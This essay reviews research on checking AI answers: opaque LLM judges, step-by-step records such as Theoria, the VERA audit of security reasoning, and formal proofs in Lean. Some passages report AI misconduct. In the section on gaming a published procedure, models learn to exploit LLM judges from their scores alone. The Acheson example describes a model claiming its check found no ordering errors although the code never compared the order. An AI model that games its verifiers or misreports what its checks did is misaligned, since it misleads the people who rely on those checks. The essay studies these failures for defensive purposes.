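A parent without a record of the steps could ask a pharmacist instead. People need evidence about the case to contest a verdict, but that evidence can come from a source other than the verifier. The premise is therefore too strong. People can find and repair errors behind an opaque verdict, but they first need some reason to suspect an error, and then they have to redo the work themselves.

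Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can also take responsibility for tools they don't fully understand, as they already do with MRI scanners. But they don't think a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction supports either choice, so the doctors still have to deliberate.

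Véliz and colleagues argue that opacity can interfere with deliberation between doctors and patients. If an opaque algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy, the doctor and patient can't easily tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. The algorithm's past accuracy doesn't help here, because no test set contains the right answer for this patient. If a record of the algorithm's reasoning stated the assumption, the patient could reject it.

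People responsible for a decision have to defend it to others, and in some fields the law requires them to give reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations of an opaque system can help clinicians justify decisions they made using it. That seems plausible, but an approximate explanation of the system supports a decision less strongly than evidence about the patient does.

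### Error rates that change

Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. Patients in one postal area live near a toxic factory, so the algorithm correctly learns to diagnose serious cancer there in doubtful cases. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on making the same diagnosis, and some patients will have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody sees what would have happened to those patients without the operation. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. But if the diagnosis listed "lives near the factory" as a reason, a doctor who knew about the closure could object the first time the mistake occurred.

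Reliability can also differ between places. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

The correction Choi and colleagues use assumes that the judge's error rates are stable and that the labelled sample is representative. In the earlier example, the model is right 84% of the time and the judge misses 10% of the model's errors, so 1.6% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If the judge also accepts 95% of the right answers, it accepts 81.4% of all answers.

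Now users start asking harder questions. The model is right only 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 27% of the wrong answers. The judge still accepts 81.4% of all answers, so the correction formula with the old rates still gives an accuracy of 84%. But accepted wrong answers now make up 5.4% of the total, more than three times as many as before.

Reliabilists accept that new evidence can overturn the reasons a good record provides, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes as defeasible. In this example the new evidence would have to be fresh human labels. A developer who pays for a new sample every month will probably notice the change, although some users will have received wrong answers by then.

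Inspectable verifiers can also drift. The language models that check Theoria's steps may miss more errors as the questions become unfamiliar. But a step record lets an auditor find some faults without knowing the right answer, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic can raise the same objection to inspectable verifiers as to trusting a second model. Someone has to check the record, and the sceptic can ask who checks that person.

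Durán and Jongsma use a version of this argument against transparency. To explain an opaque algorithm, developers often add a second program, which might produce a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the result. Since the second program is opaque too, a user who trusts the heat map is still relying on a program they can't inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts such explanations, but concludes that medicine should not use opaque models.

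The argument is strong against heat maps, but it doesn't apply to independent evidence about the answer itself, such as the label on the bottle. Bowers and Ludäscher draw on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a claim, and the context of justification, which is how others test it. A model can arrive at a claim by any means, as long as others can test it without trusting the model.

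Every chain of checks has to end somewhere. For a formal proof, it ends with a heavily audited proof checker and a person who reads the theorem. For the syrup, it ends with the label and some arithmetic. For a calibrated judge, it ends with the people who labelled the sample, and they make mistakes too. Stopping at any of these points is defensible, but stopping at an uncalibrated judge is not, because nobody knows its error rate on the answers in question.

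Step records are a harder case when language models check them. Saldivar and Slivinski concede that judges trained on the same data may share blind spots about a cited theorem. They also note that some misreadings of a question leave no trace in the later steps. For example, if the first line of a record turns "at most" into "at least", every later step may still be valid. A reader who compares that line with the question can catch the mistake, but could also misread the question in the same way.

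### Gaming a published procedure

Publishing a verifier's rules can help people satisfy them without sound reasoning. Someone who knows that every step needs a justification can attach a real citation that doesn't support the claim, so keeping the rules secret might seem safer.

Keeping a judge's workings secret offers limited protection. When Liu and colleagues trained models against LLM judges, the models learned to exploit the judges using only the scores they received. Anyone who can submit many answers and see the verdicts can look for weaknesses in the same way.

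How much knowing the verification procedure helps a model cheat depends on the verifier's soundness. Amit and colleagues train models to prove each answer correct through an interactive proof, in which a verification algorithm sends the model queries and checks its replies. The algorithm's soundness guarantee covers every input and every model, including one built to get wrong answers accepted, so the procedure can safely be published. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for arguments in ordinary language.

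The nearest evidence for high-stakes reasoning comes from Saldivar and Slivinski, who tested verifiers on 95 arguments with one planted error each. Step-by-step checking caught 90 of the errors, and a single overall judgement by the same model caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where step-by-step checking caught 29 of 32 errors and the overall judgement caught 20.

Catching a single planted error is easier than stopping an attacker who keeps trying. If each hidden premise has a 3 in 32 chance of getting past the step checks, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker only has to get past the overall judgement, the chance is 99%. The step record makes cheating harder, but a developer who publishes the rules would still be wise to limit the number of attempts.

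### Where each side is strongest

Reliabilism is most convincing when an algorithm handles many similar cases and the outcomes soon show whether it was right. Skin lesion classification is a good example. A biopsy can show whether a mole is malignant, patients have no motive to deceive the algorithm, and nobody can explain in a few checkable steps why one mole looks more dangerous than another. Refusing the more accurate classifier because it can't give reasons could lead to deaths, as London argues.

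The case for inspectability is strongest when errors would otherwise stay hidden, as with unnecessary surgery, or when someone stands to gain from a wrong answer. It also depends on an answer being much easier to check than to find. A developer can use both kinds of verifier together. When Theoria and one of the opaque judges both accepted an answer to the expert-level questions, it was right 95–96% of the time, though requiring both to accept reduced coverage from 57% to 42–47%.

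In Durán and Jongsma's chemotherapy example, relying on the system's record seems to help medical staff only if the dose is hard to check. Oncologists calculate many chemotherapy doses from the patient's height and weight with a published formula, so a system could show its calculation and a pharmacist could repeat it in a minute or two. A hospital that can check doses this quickly has little reason to rely on the system's record alone.

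## Checking an argument step by step against a written record

A pharmacist can repeat a chemotherapy calculation in a minute or two because it is a short list of steps. A language model usually gives its argument as prose, so someone has to turn the prose into steps before anyone can check them one at a time. In a July 2026 preprint, the independent researchers Saldivar and Slivinski described Theoria, which turns the prose into steps automatically.

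### From prose to a record

Theoria begins with a solver, a language model that answers the question and searches the web for any claim it isn't sure of. A rewriter, also a language model, turns the solver's argument into a series of states. The first state sets out the problem, the last contains the answer, and each state should differ only slightly from the one before. The rewriter must justify every change with a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.

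Language models then act as judges, checking the first state and every step. They are given the text before and after each change. Different judges handle different types of justification. They also have tools such as web search, so they can look for a cited source.

Judges that examine single steps can object to harmless shortcuts that any expert would take, so a filter discards pedantic objections. If an objection survives the filter, Theoria may still answer it by adding one standard assumption from the field. The assumption must be one that practitioners make by default, be stated in a published source, and remove the objection completely. The record then lists the assumption, so a reader can disagree with it.

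Objections that still stand go back to the rewriter, which can correct the record or ask the solver for a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, Theoria either accepts the answer or declines it. It never returns an answer with a low confidence score. The filter and the added assumptions make Theoria less likely to decline good answers, but they can also let errors through. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that the filter may discard a serious objection and that Theoria may treat a doubtful assumption as standard.

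### A licence for every change

Saldivar and Slivinski call their central rule "completeness of change". For each step *i* it requires that

Δ(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *S*ᵢ) ⊆ *L*(*e*ᵢ)

*S*ᵢ₋₁ and *S*ᵢ are the states before and after the step, and Δ is the set of differences between them. *L*(*e*ᵢ) is the set of changes that the justification *e*ᵢ permits. A step breaks the rule if any difference is not in *L*(*e*ᵢ).

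In the example of the child's syrup, one state might describe the answer as the volume that contains 270 mg, and the next might give it as 5.4 ml, with the computation 270 ÷ 250 × 5 as justification. The computation supports the arithmetic, but the step also introduces a strength of 250 mg per 5 ml. That strength appears in neither the question nor the earlier state, so a judge should reject the step.

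The rewriter could try to repair the record by claiming that the question gave the strength, but a judge can check that claim against the question. The rewriter could also cite the label of a real product with this strength. This is harder to catch because the citation is genuine, even though it doesn't show that the parent has that product. Theoria shouldn't add the strength as a standard assumption either, since the syrup comes in more than one strength and a pharmacist wouldn't assume one.

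### Two ways to miss an error

Saldivar and Slivinski distinguish between errors that never become visible in the record (exposure failures) and errors that are visible but that a judge overlooks (judge failures). The chance of missing an error is therefore

P(missed) = P(not visible) + P(visible) × P(overlooked given visible)

If 10% of errors never become visible and the judges overlook 5% of the rest, they miss 14.5% of errors in total. Perfect judges would still miss 10%, and only better records could reduce that.

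The rule should help most with hidden premises, which are easy to miss in fluent prose but appear in the record as changes with no justification. Invented citations should also be easier to catch, because each citation has to justify a particular change. Saldivar and Slivinski predicted no advantage for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, since a wrong sum is just as visible in prose as in a record.

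The rule doesn't help with a misread question if the judge of the first state makes the same mistake. More generally, Saldivar and Slivinski argue that no verifier of this kind can detect an error that makes no visible difference between states.

### Results on expert questions

Theoria's main test used 185 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Saldivar and Slivinski had drawn 200 at random but lost 15 to crashes and content filters. The two opaque judges, Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 model, scored each whole answer from 0 to 1.

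| Method | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 185 | 155 | 30 | 83.8% |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus, 105 highest scores | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 105 highest scores | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus, free to decline | 148 | 134 | 14 | 90.5% |

Theoria and the opaque judges each roughly halved the solver's error rate at the same number of acceptances. The 95% interval for Theoria's precision is 84.5% to 95.4%.

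Holding the judges to 105 acceptances is a little artificial, because a developer would need to see all the scores before choosing the cut-off. When Opus could decline any answer it was unsure of, it accepted 38 more correct answers than Theoria and 5 more wrong ones. Theoria avoided some errors by being more cautious. Of the 52 answers that Opus accepted and Theoria declined, 10 were wrong, compared with 4 of the 96 that both accepted.

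The solver had been wrong on 22 of the 80 questions that Theoria declined, or 27.5%. The paper also gives a figure of 42.5%, on which it bases its claim that declined answers are five times as likely to be wrong as accepted ones. The higher figure may include answers the solver proposed later, during the repair loop.

Saldivar and Slivinski argue that Theoria and the opaque judges fail on different questions because they work differently. The evidence for this is mixed. Theoria and Opus shared only 2 of the 14 questions that at least one of them got wrong, but Theoria and GPT-5.5 shared 4 of 11, the same overlap as between the two opaque judges. The overlap analysis also counts eight errors for Theoria instead of nine, and three of the nine are missing from its list.

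Of the 105 accepted answers, 73 were in mathematics, only three were in biology or medicine, and one was in engineering. The test therefore provides little evidence about the fields where a false acceptance would do the most harm.

On GPQA Diamond, where Theoria declined 26 correct answers, its coverage depended heavily on the subject. It accepted all seven answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the difficulty of expressing multi-stage chemical syntheses in Theoria's format. They also concede that its three types of justification may be too few for statistics or experimental science, and suggest adding measurements, statistical inferences and modelling assumptions. Medical arguments would probably need all three of these additions.

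### The score of 105 out of 105

Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 105 out of 105, which counts an answer as correct if it differs from the answer key in a defensible way, for example because the question is ambiguous. Such a score is useful because expert test sets contain mistakes, but this one conflicts with the paper's own evidence.

A panel of four language models voted twice on the nine accepted answers that didn't match the key, first with the answers unlabelled and then with labels showing which was Theoria's. The panel favoured Theoria on two questions and the key on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six. The vote for the key was three to none in the first round, with one model undecided, and four to none in the second. If Theoria's answer to that question is wrong, its score is at most 104 out of 105. Adding only the two answers the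 panel favoured to the 96 that matched the key gives 98 out of 105, or 93.3%.

The opaque judges didn't get the same review because, according to the paper, they produce only a score, with no steps to examine. But the dispute was about the final answers, which a panel can compare with the key whether or not there is a record. One of the two answers the panel favoured was also counted as an error for the GPT-5.5 judge, so the same leniency would probably have raised that judge's score too. The panel's members came from the same two model families as the opaque judges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent votes would be.

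### Planted errors

The strongest evidence for Theoria comes from the 95 arguments with planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski used a machine to generate them across 15 fields. They used GPT-5.5 with web search for both the step-by-step checks and the overall judgements.

| Type of error | Arguments | Caught step by step | Caught by overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
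| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The step checks caught twelve errors that the overall judgement missed, and the overall judgement caught one that the step checks missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0017). Apart from hidden premises, the totals differ only by two fabricated citations, too few to show much. In an earlier set of 24 handmade errors, the step checks caught all of them and the overall judgement missed two, both hidden premises.

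Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the difference to the format, since the model was the same. But the format combines separate steps, specialised judges and a view of the text before and after each change. The overall judgement had none of these, so the test can't show which of them mattered. A developer could also tell an ordinary judge to list every unstated assumption before giving its verdict. This would take much less computation, but the test doesn't show how well it would work.

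As the paper acknowledges, nobody trained a model to get errors past Theoria's judges, so the test can't show whether they would resist reward hacking better than other LLM judges.

### How much to check at once

Splitting an argument into parts may help even without a rule about changes. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of an argument a model checks at once and how much of the earlier argument it can see.

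In the first test, a program took eight four-digit numbers, added each pair of neighbours, and repeated this with the results until one number was left, which takes 28 additions. In about half the cases, it changed one digit of one result. The score was the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct calculations that the model accepted and the percentage of faulty ones in which it found the first error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole calculation at once and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time. For a calculation with only one addition, the two methods scored about the same.

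The prompt for the whole calculation had also told the model to examine every equation, and the model's written reasoning looked as if it had. Separate calls to the model ensured that it actually checked each addition.

Prose is harder to divide into steps. Fang and colleagues had models check written solutions to mathematics problems one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs available. On Olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 57.0% of faulty solutions, up from 30.9% when it read the whole solution at once. But it accepted only 64.6% of correct solutions, down from 90.0%. Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar trade-off, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved on both measures.

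Checking smaller units with less context can give worse results. An earlier method, PARC, first picks out the premises each step needs. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.5 with PARC and 72.7 with whole paragraphs. Fang and colleagues took PARC's scores from its developers' published replies to reviewers and did not rerun it. They think picking out premises is unreliable in loosely written text, since a missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported. If they are right, the same problem could explain why Theoria declines some correct answers.

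The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may need less help with short arguments. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The model then checked each module separately. In one Olympiad proof, an earlier result said that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later module used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2, and the model caught the mistake when it checked that module.

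On competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the faulty steps with either method but raised fewer false alarms when checking modules. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, checking modules also found substantially more of the errors. Barkallah and colleagues expected an advantage on long texts because language models tend to do worse as their input grows, and modules stay short however long the proof is.

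### Who writes the record

These systems depend on how a model divides or rewrites the argument, and rewriting can hide an error as well as expose it. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) describes how this might happen. If an argument breaks a condition in the question, a rewriter that has seen the argument may leave that condition out of the record, which then looks consistent.

In VeryTrace, one model therefore extracts the facts and conditions from the question without seeing the argument. Another model then uses this list to translate the argument into steps. If the solver has read "at most" as "at least", the correct condition is more likely to be in the record and to conflict with a later step. For the syrup, the list should contain the child's weight and the dose but no strength. The protection is incomplete because the first model may also list assumptions the question only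 implies, and could wrongly include a strength among them.

Barkallah and colleagues' system can instead compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any discrepancies before it checks the modules. This helps when rewriting changes the argument, but not when the argument is based on a misreading of the question.

A program can do some of the checks. Theoria leaves even computations to language models with tools, which Saldivar and Slivinski list as a limitation. VeryTrace runs computations as code and uses a language model only for steps that code can't settle. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a model translates the premises and conclusion of each step into a formal language, and a logic solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. These checks run while the main model is still reasoning, and a log records each result. The solver can't check the translation itself,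 so a translation error can still lead it to approve a bad step.

### Correct verdicts with faulty reasoning

Code suits this approach because a program can check many claims about code against the code itself. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that audits a model's reasoning about security flaws in software.

One of their examples is a function that releases a block of memory and then tries to read from it, a flaw known as use-after-free. A model correctly reported the flaw but put it in the wrong place, because it relied on an outdated comment suggesting that an earlier line released the memory. An LLM judge relied on the same comment and approved the explanation. A programmer who followed that explanation might have repaired the wrong line.

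VERA makes the model fill in a structured record. The model lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how each operation changes the state of the memory (for example from allocated to freed), assesses each type of flaw, and gives a verdict. VERA then runs eight checks. Five use only ordinary code, two rely mainly on a language model, and one combines both. In the example, VERA can check the claim that the earlier line frees the memory against the code and find no such operation.

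Hu and colleagues collected more than 1,500 records from each of six models and compared the faults behind correct and incorrect verdicts.

| Fault that VERA flagged | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or invented | 51% | 48% |
| Step refers to an undeclared path through the code | 23% | 22% |
| Relevant operation missing from the trace | 31% | 31% |
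| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict and record don't agree | 64% | 59% |

The models' reasoning appears to be about as faulty when their verdicts are right as when they are wrong. This matters to someone who has to repair the code, but it also means that VERA's flags are almost no help in judging whether a verdict is correct, whereas Theoria's decisions were at least some help. Some of VERA's flags may also be minor, since an incomplete list of variables counts as a fault even if the missing variable made no difference.

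The paper's more striking figures need similar care. Its abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the closest figure in the manual audit covers only one model's claims of outside knowledge. Two experts read explanations from four models for that audit. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known bug, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited any. Between 19% and 34% of each model's answers contained claims that the experts couldn't verify from the code.

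Hu and colleagues also report that an LLM judge missed 87% of the reasoning errors VERA found. They measured this against VERA's own flags, not human-confirmed errors. And the judge read free-form explanations, which may not contain the same mistakes as the structured records.

In a fairer test, VERA and LLM judges checked structured records containing planted faults. VERA found every undeclared path, wrong state change and contradictory verdict, with false alarms in at most 5% of cases, but only 53–68% of missing or invented variables and operations. Mistral Large, given the same records and list of checks, found 98–100% of the missing or invented items with at most 2% false alarms. A language model can therefore be the better checker on some tasks once the claims are in a structured record.

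Some models still had difficulty detecting unsupported assumptions, the nearest equivalent of hidden premises. VERA found 20–47% of them with GPT-4.1, 41–55% with DeepSeek-V3 and 90–100% with Mistral Large, depending on the type of security flaw. The figures were almost the same when the language models did all eight checks themselves, so detecting these assumptions depended far more on the choice of model than on VERA's use of ordinary code for other checks.

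## Formal proofs and executable checks

Theoria and VERA both use language models for at least some of their checks, so a mistake can still get past them. For some claims, a program can do all the checking by fixed rules, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the program or write their own. Someone still has to tell the program what to check, and a mistake at that point can make a wrong answer look proven.

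### A certificate for a prime number

The certificate that Bowers and Ludäscher obtained from a language model for *N* = 474,397,531 shows how much easier checking can be than finding. It consists of the factorization

*N* − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

and a number, *a* = 46,305,020, which number theorists call a witness. It has to meet five conditions:

*a*^(*N* − 1) ≡ 1 (mod *N*)

*a*^((*N* − 1)/*p*) ≢ 1 (mod *N*), for each of *p* = 2, 3, 5 and 251

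The first condition is that *a*^(*N* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. The other four are that the smaller powers leave a remainder other than 1.

Smaller numbers show why this proves that *N* is prime. The successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, and then the cycle repeats, so every number from 1 to 6 appears. The powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 7, 5 and 1 when divided by 9. The numbers 3 and 6 never appear because they share the factor 3 with 9, so no multiple of them can leave a remainder of 1. A cycle can include every number from 1 to *N* − 1 only if none of them shares a factor with *N* other than 1, and then *N* is prime.

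The five conditions show that the powers of *a* go through a full cycle of this kind. By the first condition, the powers return to 1 after *N* − 1 steps, so the length of the cycle divides *N* − 1. If the cycle were shorter than *N* − 1, its length would also divide (*N* − 1)/*p* for one of the four primes *p*, and *a* raised to that number would leave a remainder of 1. The other four conditions rule this out, so the cycle contains *N* − 1 different remainders, which are all the numbers from 1 to *N* − 1. The checker also has to confirm that 251 is prime, which takes a few divisions. In certificates for larger numbers, each large factor needs its own certificate.

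A computer can work out each power by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder each time. The whole check takes fewer than 300 multiplications, whereas trial division, dividing *N* by every whole number up to its square root, takes more than 20,000 steps. Bowers and Ludäscher say a pocket calculator is enough, which is optimistic because the products have up to 18 digits. A computer does either test in a fraction of a second for a number this small, but for a prime with 100 digits, trial division would take around 10⁵⁰ steps, while checking a certificate would take thousands. Producing the certificate can still be hard because it requires factorizing *N* − 1.

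### What a proof assistant checks

The model's Lean proof covered the argument about cycles, which a sceptic might doubt, as well as the arithmetic. One file defined certificates and proved that a number with a valid certificate is prime, another supplied the number theory behind this, and a third applied the result to 474,397,531.

As a proof assistant, Lean also helps people and language models write proofs. They can use shorthand such as "simplify both sides", which the software around the kernel expands into explicit steps. The kernel checks those steps, so users still need to trust only the kernel.

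Even so, a file that Lean accepts may prove less than it seems to. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a web page by the company noze, lists three things to look for. The file may declare extra axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. Its author may have written "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then accepts everything that depends on it. Some commands also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which adds to the code that users have to trust. A reader can find added axioms by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. It is harder to act on the page's last warning, that the kernel checks the theorem as written in Lean and only a person can tell whether it is the theorem in the title.

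### Proving the wrong theorem

Suppose the label on a child's medicine allows at most four doses in 24 hours. A model suggests a dose every four hours, which is six a day, and claims this is within the limit. To check the claim formally, someone has to translate the limit into a condition on *d*, the number of doses. The correct condition is *d* ≤ 4. A translator who reads "at most" as "at least" will write *d* ≥ 4.

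| Doses in 24 hours | Correct condition, *d* ≤ 4 | Mistranslation, *d* ≥ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | False |
| 4 | True | True |
| 6 | False | True |

With the mistranslation, the kernel correctly accepts a valid proof that 6 ≥ 4, and the parent learns that a formal proof supports a schedule with two doses too many. A safe schedule of three doses would fail the same check. Someone could catch the mistake by reading the formal condition or by testing it on schedules known to be safe or unsafe, but a test with exactly four doses would miss it.

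Some sentences have no single correct translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a requirement that an infusion pump sound an alarm if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 ml. The requirement doesn't specify whether this is the volume of the bolus or the total since the pump started. A language model may pick one reading without flagging the ambiguity, so the paper's system, VERIMED, screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it.

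Experts make translation mistakes too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) reports that later researchers corrected 118 of the 371 human-written formal statements (31.8%) in ProofNet, a test set of mathematics problems. In PutnamBench, another test set, people have found at least 58 errors in 672 statements.

A program can compare a new translation with one that an expert has approved, but judging whether the two are equivalent is difficult. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a checker with unlimited powers of proof would accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, while one with very limited powers would reject harmless rewordings. The best compromise that Min and colleagues describe, BEq+, is right 98.0% of the time when it labels two statements equivalent, but it recognises only 48.3% of equivalent pairs. It also needs an approved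 translation for comparison, which usually isn't available in everyday use.

Developers therefore often ask a language model whether the translation is faithful. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026), a proof assistant runs five of the eight checks on each translation. The other three compare the translation with the original text, and a language model does at least part of that work. The one point that the kernel can't check then depends on an opaque verdict again. But the model or a human reader only has to compare the statement with the original, however long the proof is.

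### Correct answers and missing answers

Even if a problem is translated perfectly, a check may test only part of what was asked. If a model solves *x*² = 4 and answers only *x* = 2, substituting 2 confirms that answer but can't reveal that −2 is missing.

Yin separates the two guarantees in *Grading the Graders*. If *C* is the set of proposed answers and *P*(*x*) means that *x* solves the problem, substitution shows that *P*(*c*) is true for every *c* in *C*. To show that no answer is missing, a verifier has to prove that every *x* with *P*(*x*) is in *C*. For *x*² = 4, trying more values of *x* would never prove this, but one line of algebra does. The equation is the same as (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2) = 0, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is, so 2 and −2 are the only solutions.

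Yin's preprint proposes six Verification Autonomy Levels, which grade a verifier by who supplied the condition it checks and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model being checked | Nothing |
| 1 | Fixed rules taken from the question or the code | The answer fits those rules |
| 2 | Independent evidence, such as a measurement or a known answer | The proposed answers are correct |
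| 3 | A property that a program can settle completely | No answer is missing, for that property |
| 4 | A proof system for a whole field | No answer is missing, within that field |
| 5 | Any property at all | Impossible to achieve |

This single-author paper is conceptual, and its experiments are small. Yin's system, which included a program as verifier, solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 mathematics problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Language models that applied the levels to published systems agreed only moderately with Yin's classifications, and no human raters have tried applying them. The levels are useful mainly as a reminder to ask who wrote the condition.

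In traditional software verification, a person writes the specification and the program has to meet it. When a language model writes both, the check may test very little. According to Yin, Safe, a system that checks each step of a model's argument in Lean, has this problem. Lean's kernel checks the proof of each step, but a language model writes the formal statements and decides which cases to consider. If it never considers a negative *x*, every step can pass even though the answer is incomplete. Safe does report when it fails to translate a step, so a reader knows which steps are unchecked.

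Bowers and Ludäscher propose a framework called TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), in which a model returns every answer with an "evidence structure" suited to the field and the user. This might be a certificate or a formal proof in mathematics, or a map of the arguments on each side in law. Such a map can show that a position is defensible but can't prove it correct.

They tried this on *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel she never meant to stay in. A model extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of briefs, mapped 92 links showing which arguments attack or support each other, then wrote a program to check the map. The program confirms that every link joins two arguments on the list. It also prints a message that the arguments are consistent with the order of filing, but the code as printed in the paper never compares their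 order. The order it defines is also wrong, because it puts the disability organisations' brief before the respondent's, which was filed a week earlier. The model still reported that the program had found no impossible orderings. The evidence was inspectable, since anyone who reads the code can see these errors, but a user who only ran the program would have seen nothing but ticks.

A condition from an independent source is safer. In a study of fictional patients, Yin used a program to check a model's diagnoses against the Alvarado score, a published scale for suspected appendicitis. The score adds up points for eight findings, such as symptoms and blood results. In one case the model gave a confident diagnosis although laboratory results were missing. The score could have been anything from 3 to 8, too wide a range to support a diagnosis, so the program flagged the case. In another case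 a blood count was missing, but the score had to be between 7 and 9. The risk was high whatever the missing result, so the program did not flag the diagnosis. The check flagged all three overconfident diagnoses with no false alarms, but three cases are very few, and Yin had adjusted an earlier version of the check on the same patients.

### Code and company rules

Formal checks suit claims about software because programs already have exact meanings. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had one language model answer questions about code and a second turn its explanation into a list of formal facts. A logic program then tested whether those facts supported the answer.

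One example is a short program that must pass only zeros to a certain function but passes it a variable *d* set to 2. The formal facts are that *d* is not zero and that the function receives *d*. The logic program finds the fault by applying a rule that marks any such combination as unsafe.

The model answered 20 questions about whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the method caught six of its eight wrong answers. It also validated the model's reasoning about 13 of 20 real faults in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. These are small samples. Sistla and colleagues also check only whether the answer follows from the model's facts, and leave checking those facts against the code to future work. If the model had recorded *d* as zero, the program would have passed as safe. VERA partly addresses this problem by checking some of its facts against the code.

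Company policies are less exact than code, but they often contain rules that a program can apply. Amazon Web Services sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's policy document into logical rules and then tests a model's answers against them (documentation cited in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026).

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a research system that checks contracts against company policies. Its developers turn each policy into a formula made up of narrow questions about the contract. A language model answers the questions, and the formula computes the decision from the answers. A model given only the original policy was right 76.1% of the time, and one that also had a more precise version of the rule was right 84.4%. PolicyGuard was right 92–93% of the time, and it made the same decision in all ten runs for 97.0% of policy-contract pairs. Lawyers can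 edit one rule without affecting the others. The main weakness is that the model can misread a clause and give the formula a false answer.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) uses a similar division of labour to stop a chatbot from helping with unsafe requests. A language model estimates how likely each relevant fact is, and a logic program uses these probabilities to determine whether the response breaks the policy. The rate of unsafe compliance was 22.0% with no guard, 6.0% with an LLM judge and 0.5% with PL-Guard. Another language model did the scoring, so the comparison itself depends on opaque verdicts. The rate of unsafe compliance also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the system refused.

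A conclusion that follows from true premises can still mislead. If all 40 patients in a trial recovered, it follows logically that some of them recovered, but most people who read "some patients recovered" will assume that others did not. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that logical checks can't detect this problem. They suggest having a language model, which is an opaque judge, look for it, because language models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people.

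### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal proofs should be most widely applicable in mathematics, and a large OpenAI release in October 2026 shows how much they currently cover. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

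Two months earlier, OpenAI had released ten results by its Astra model, each with a Lean proof that did not use "sorry", as Quartz (2026) reported. The October release was much larger and much less thoroughly checked.

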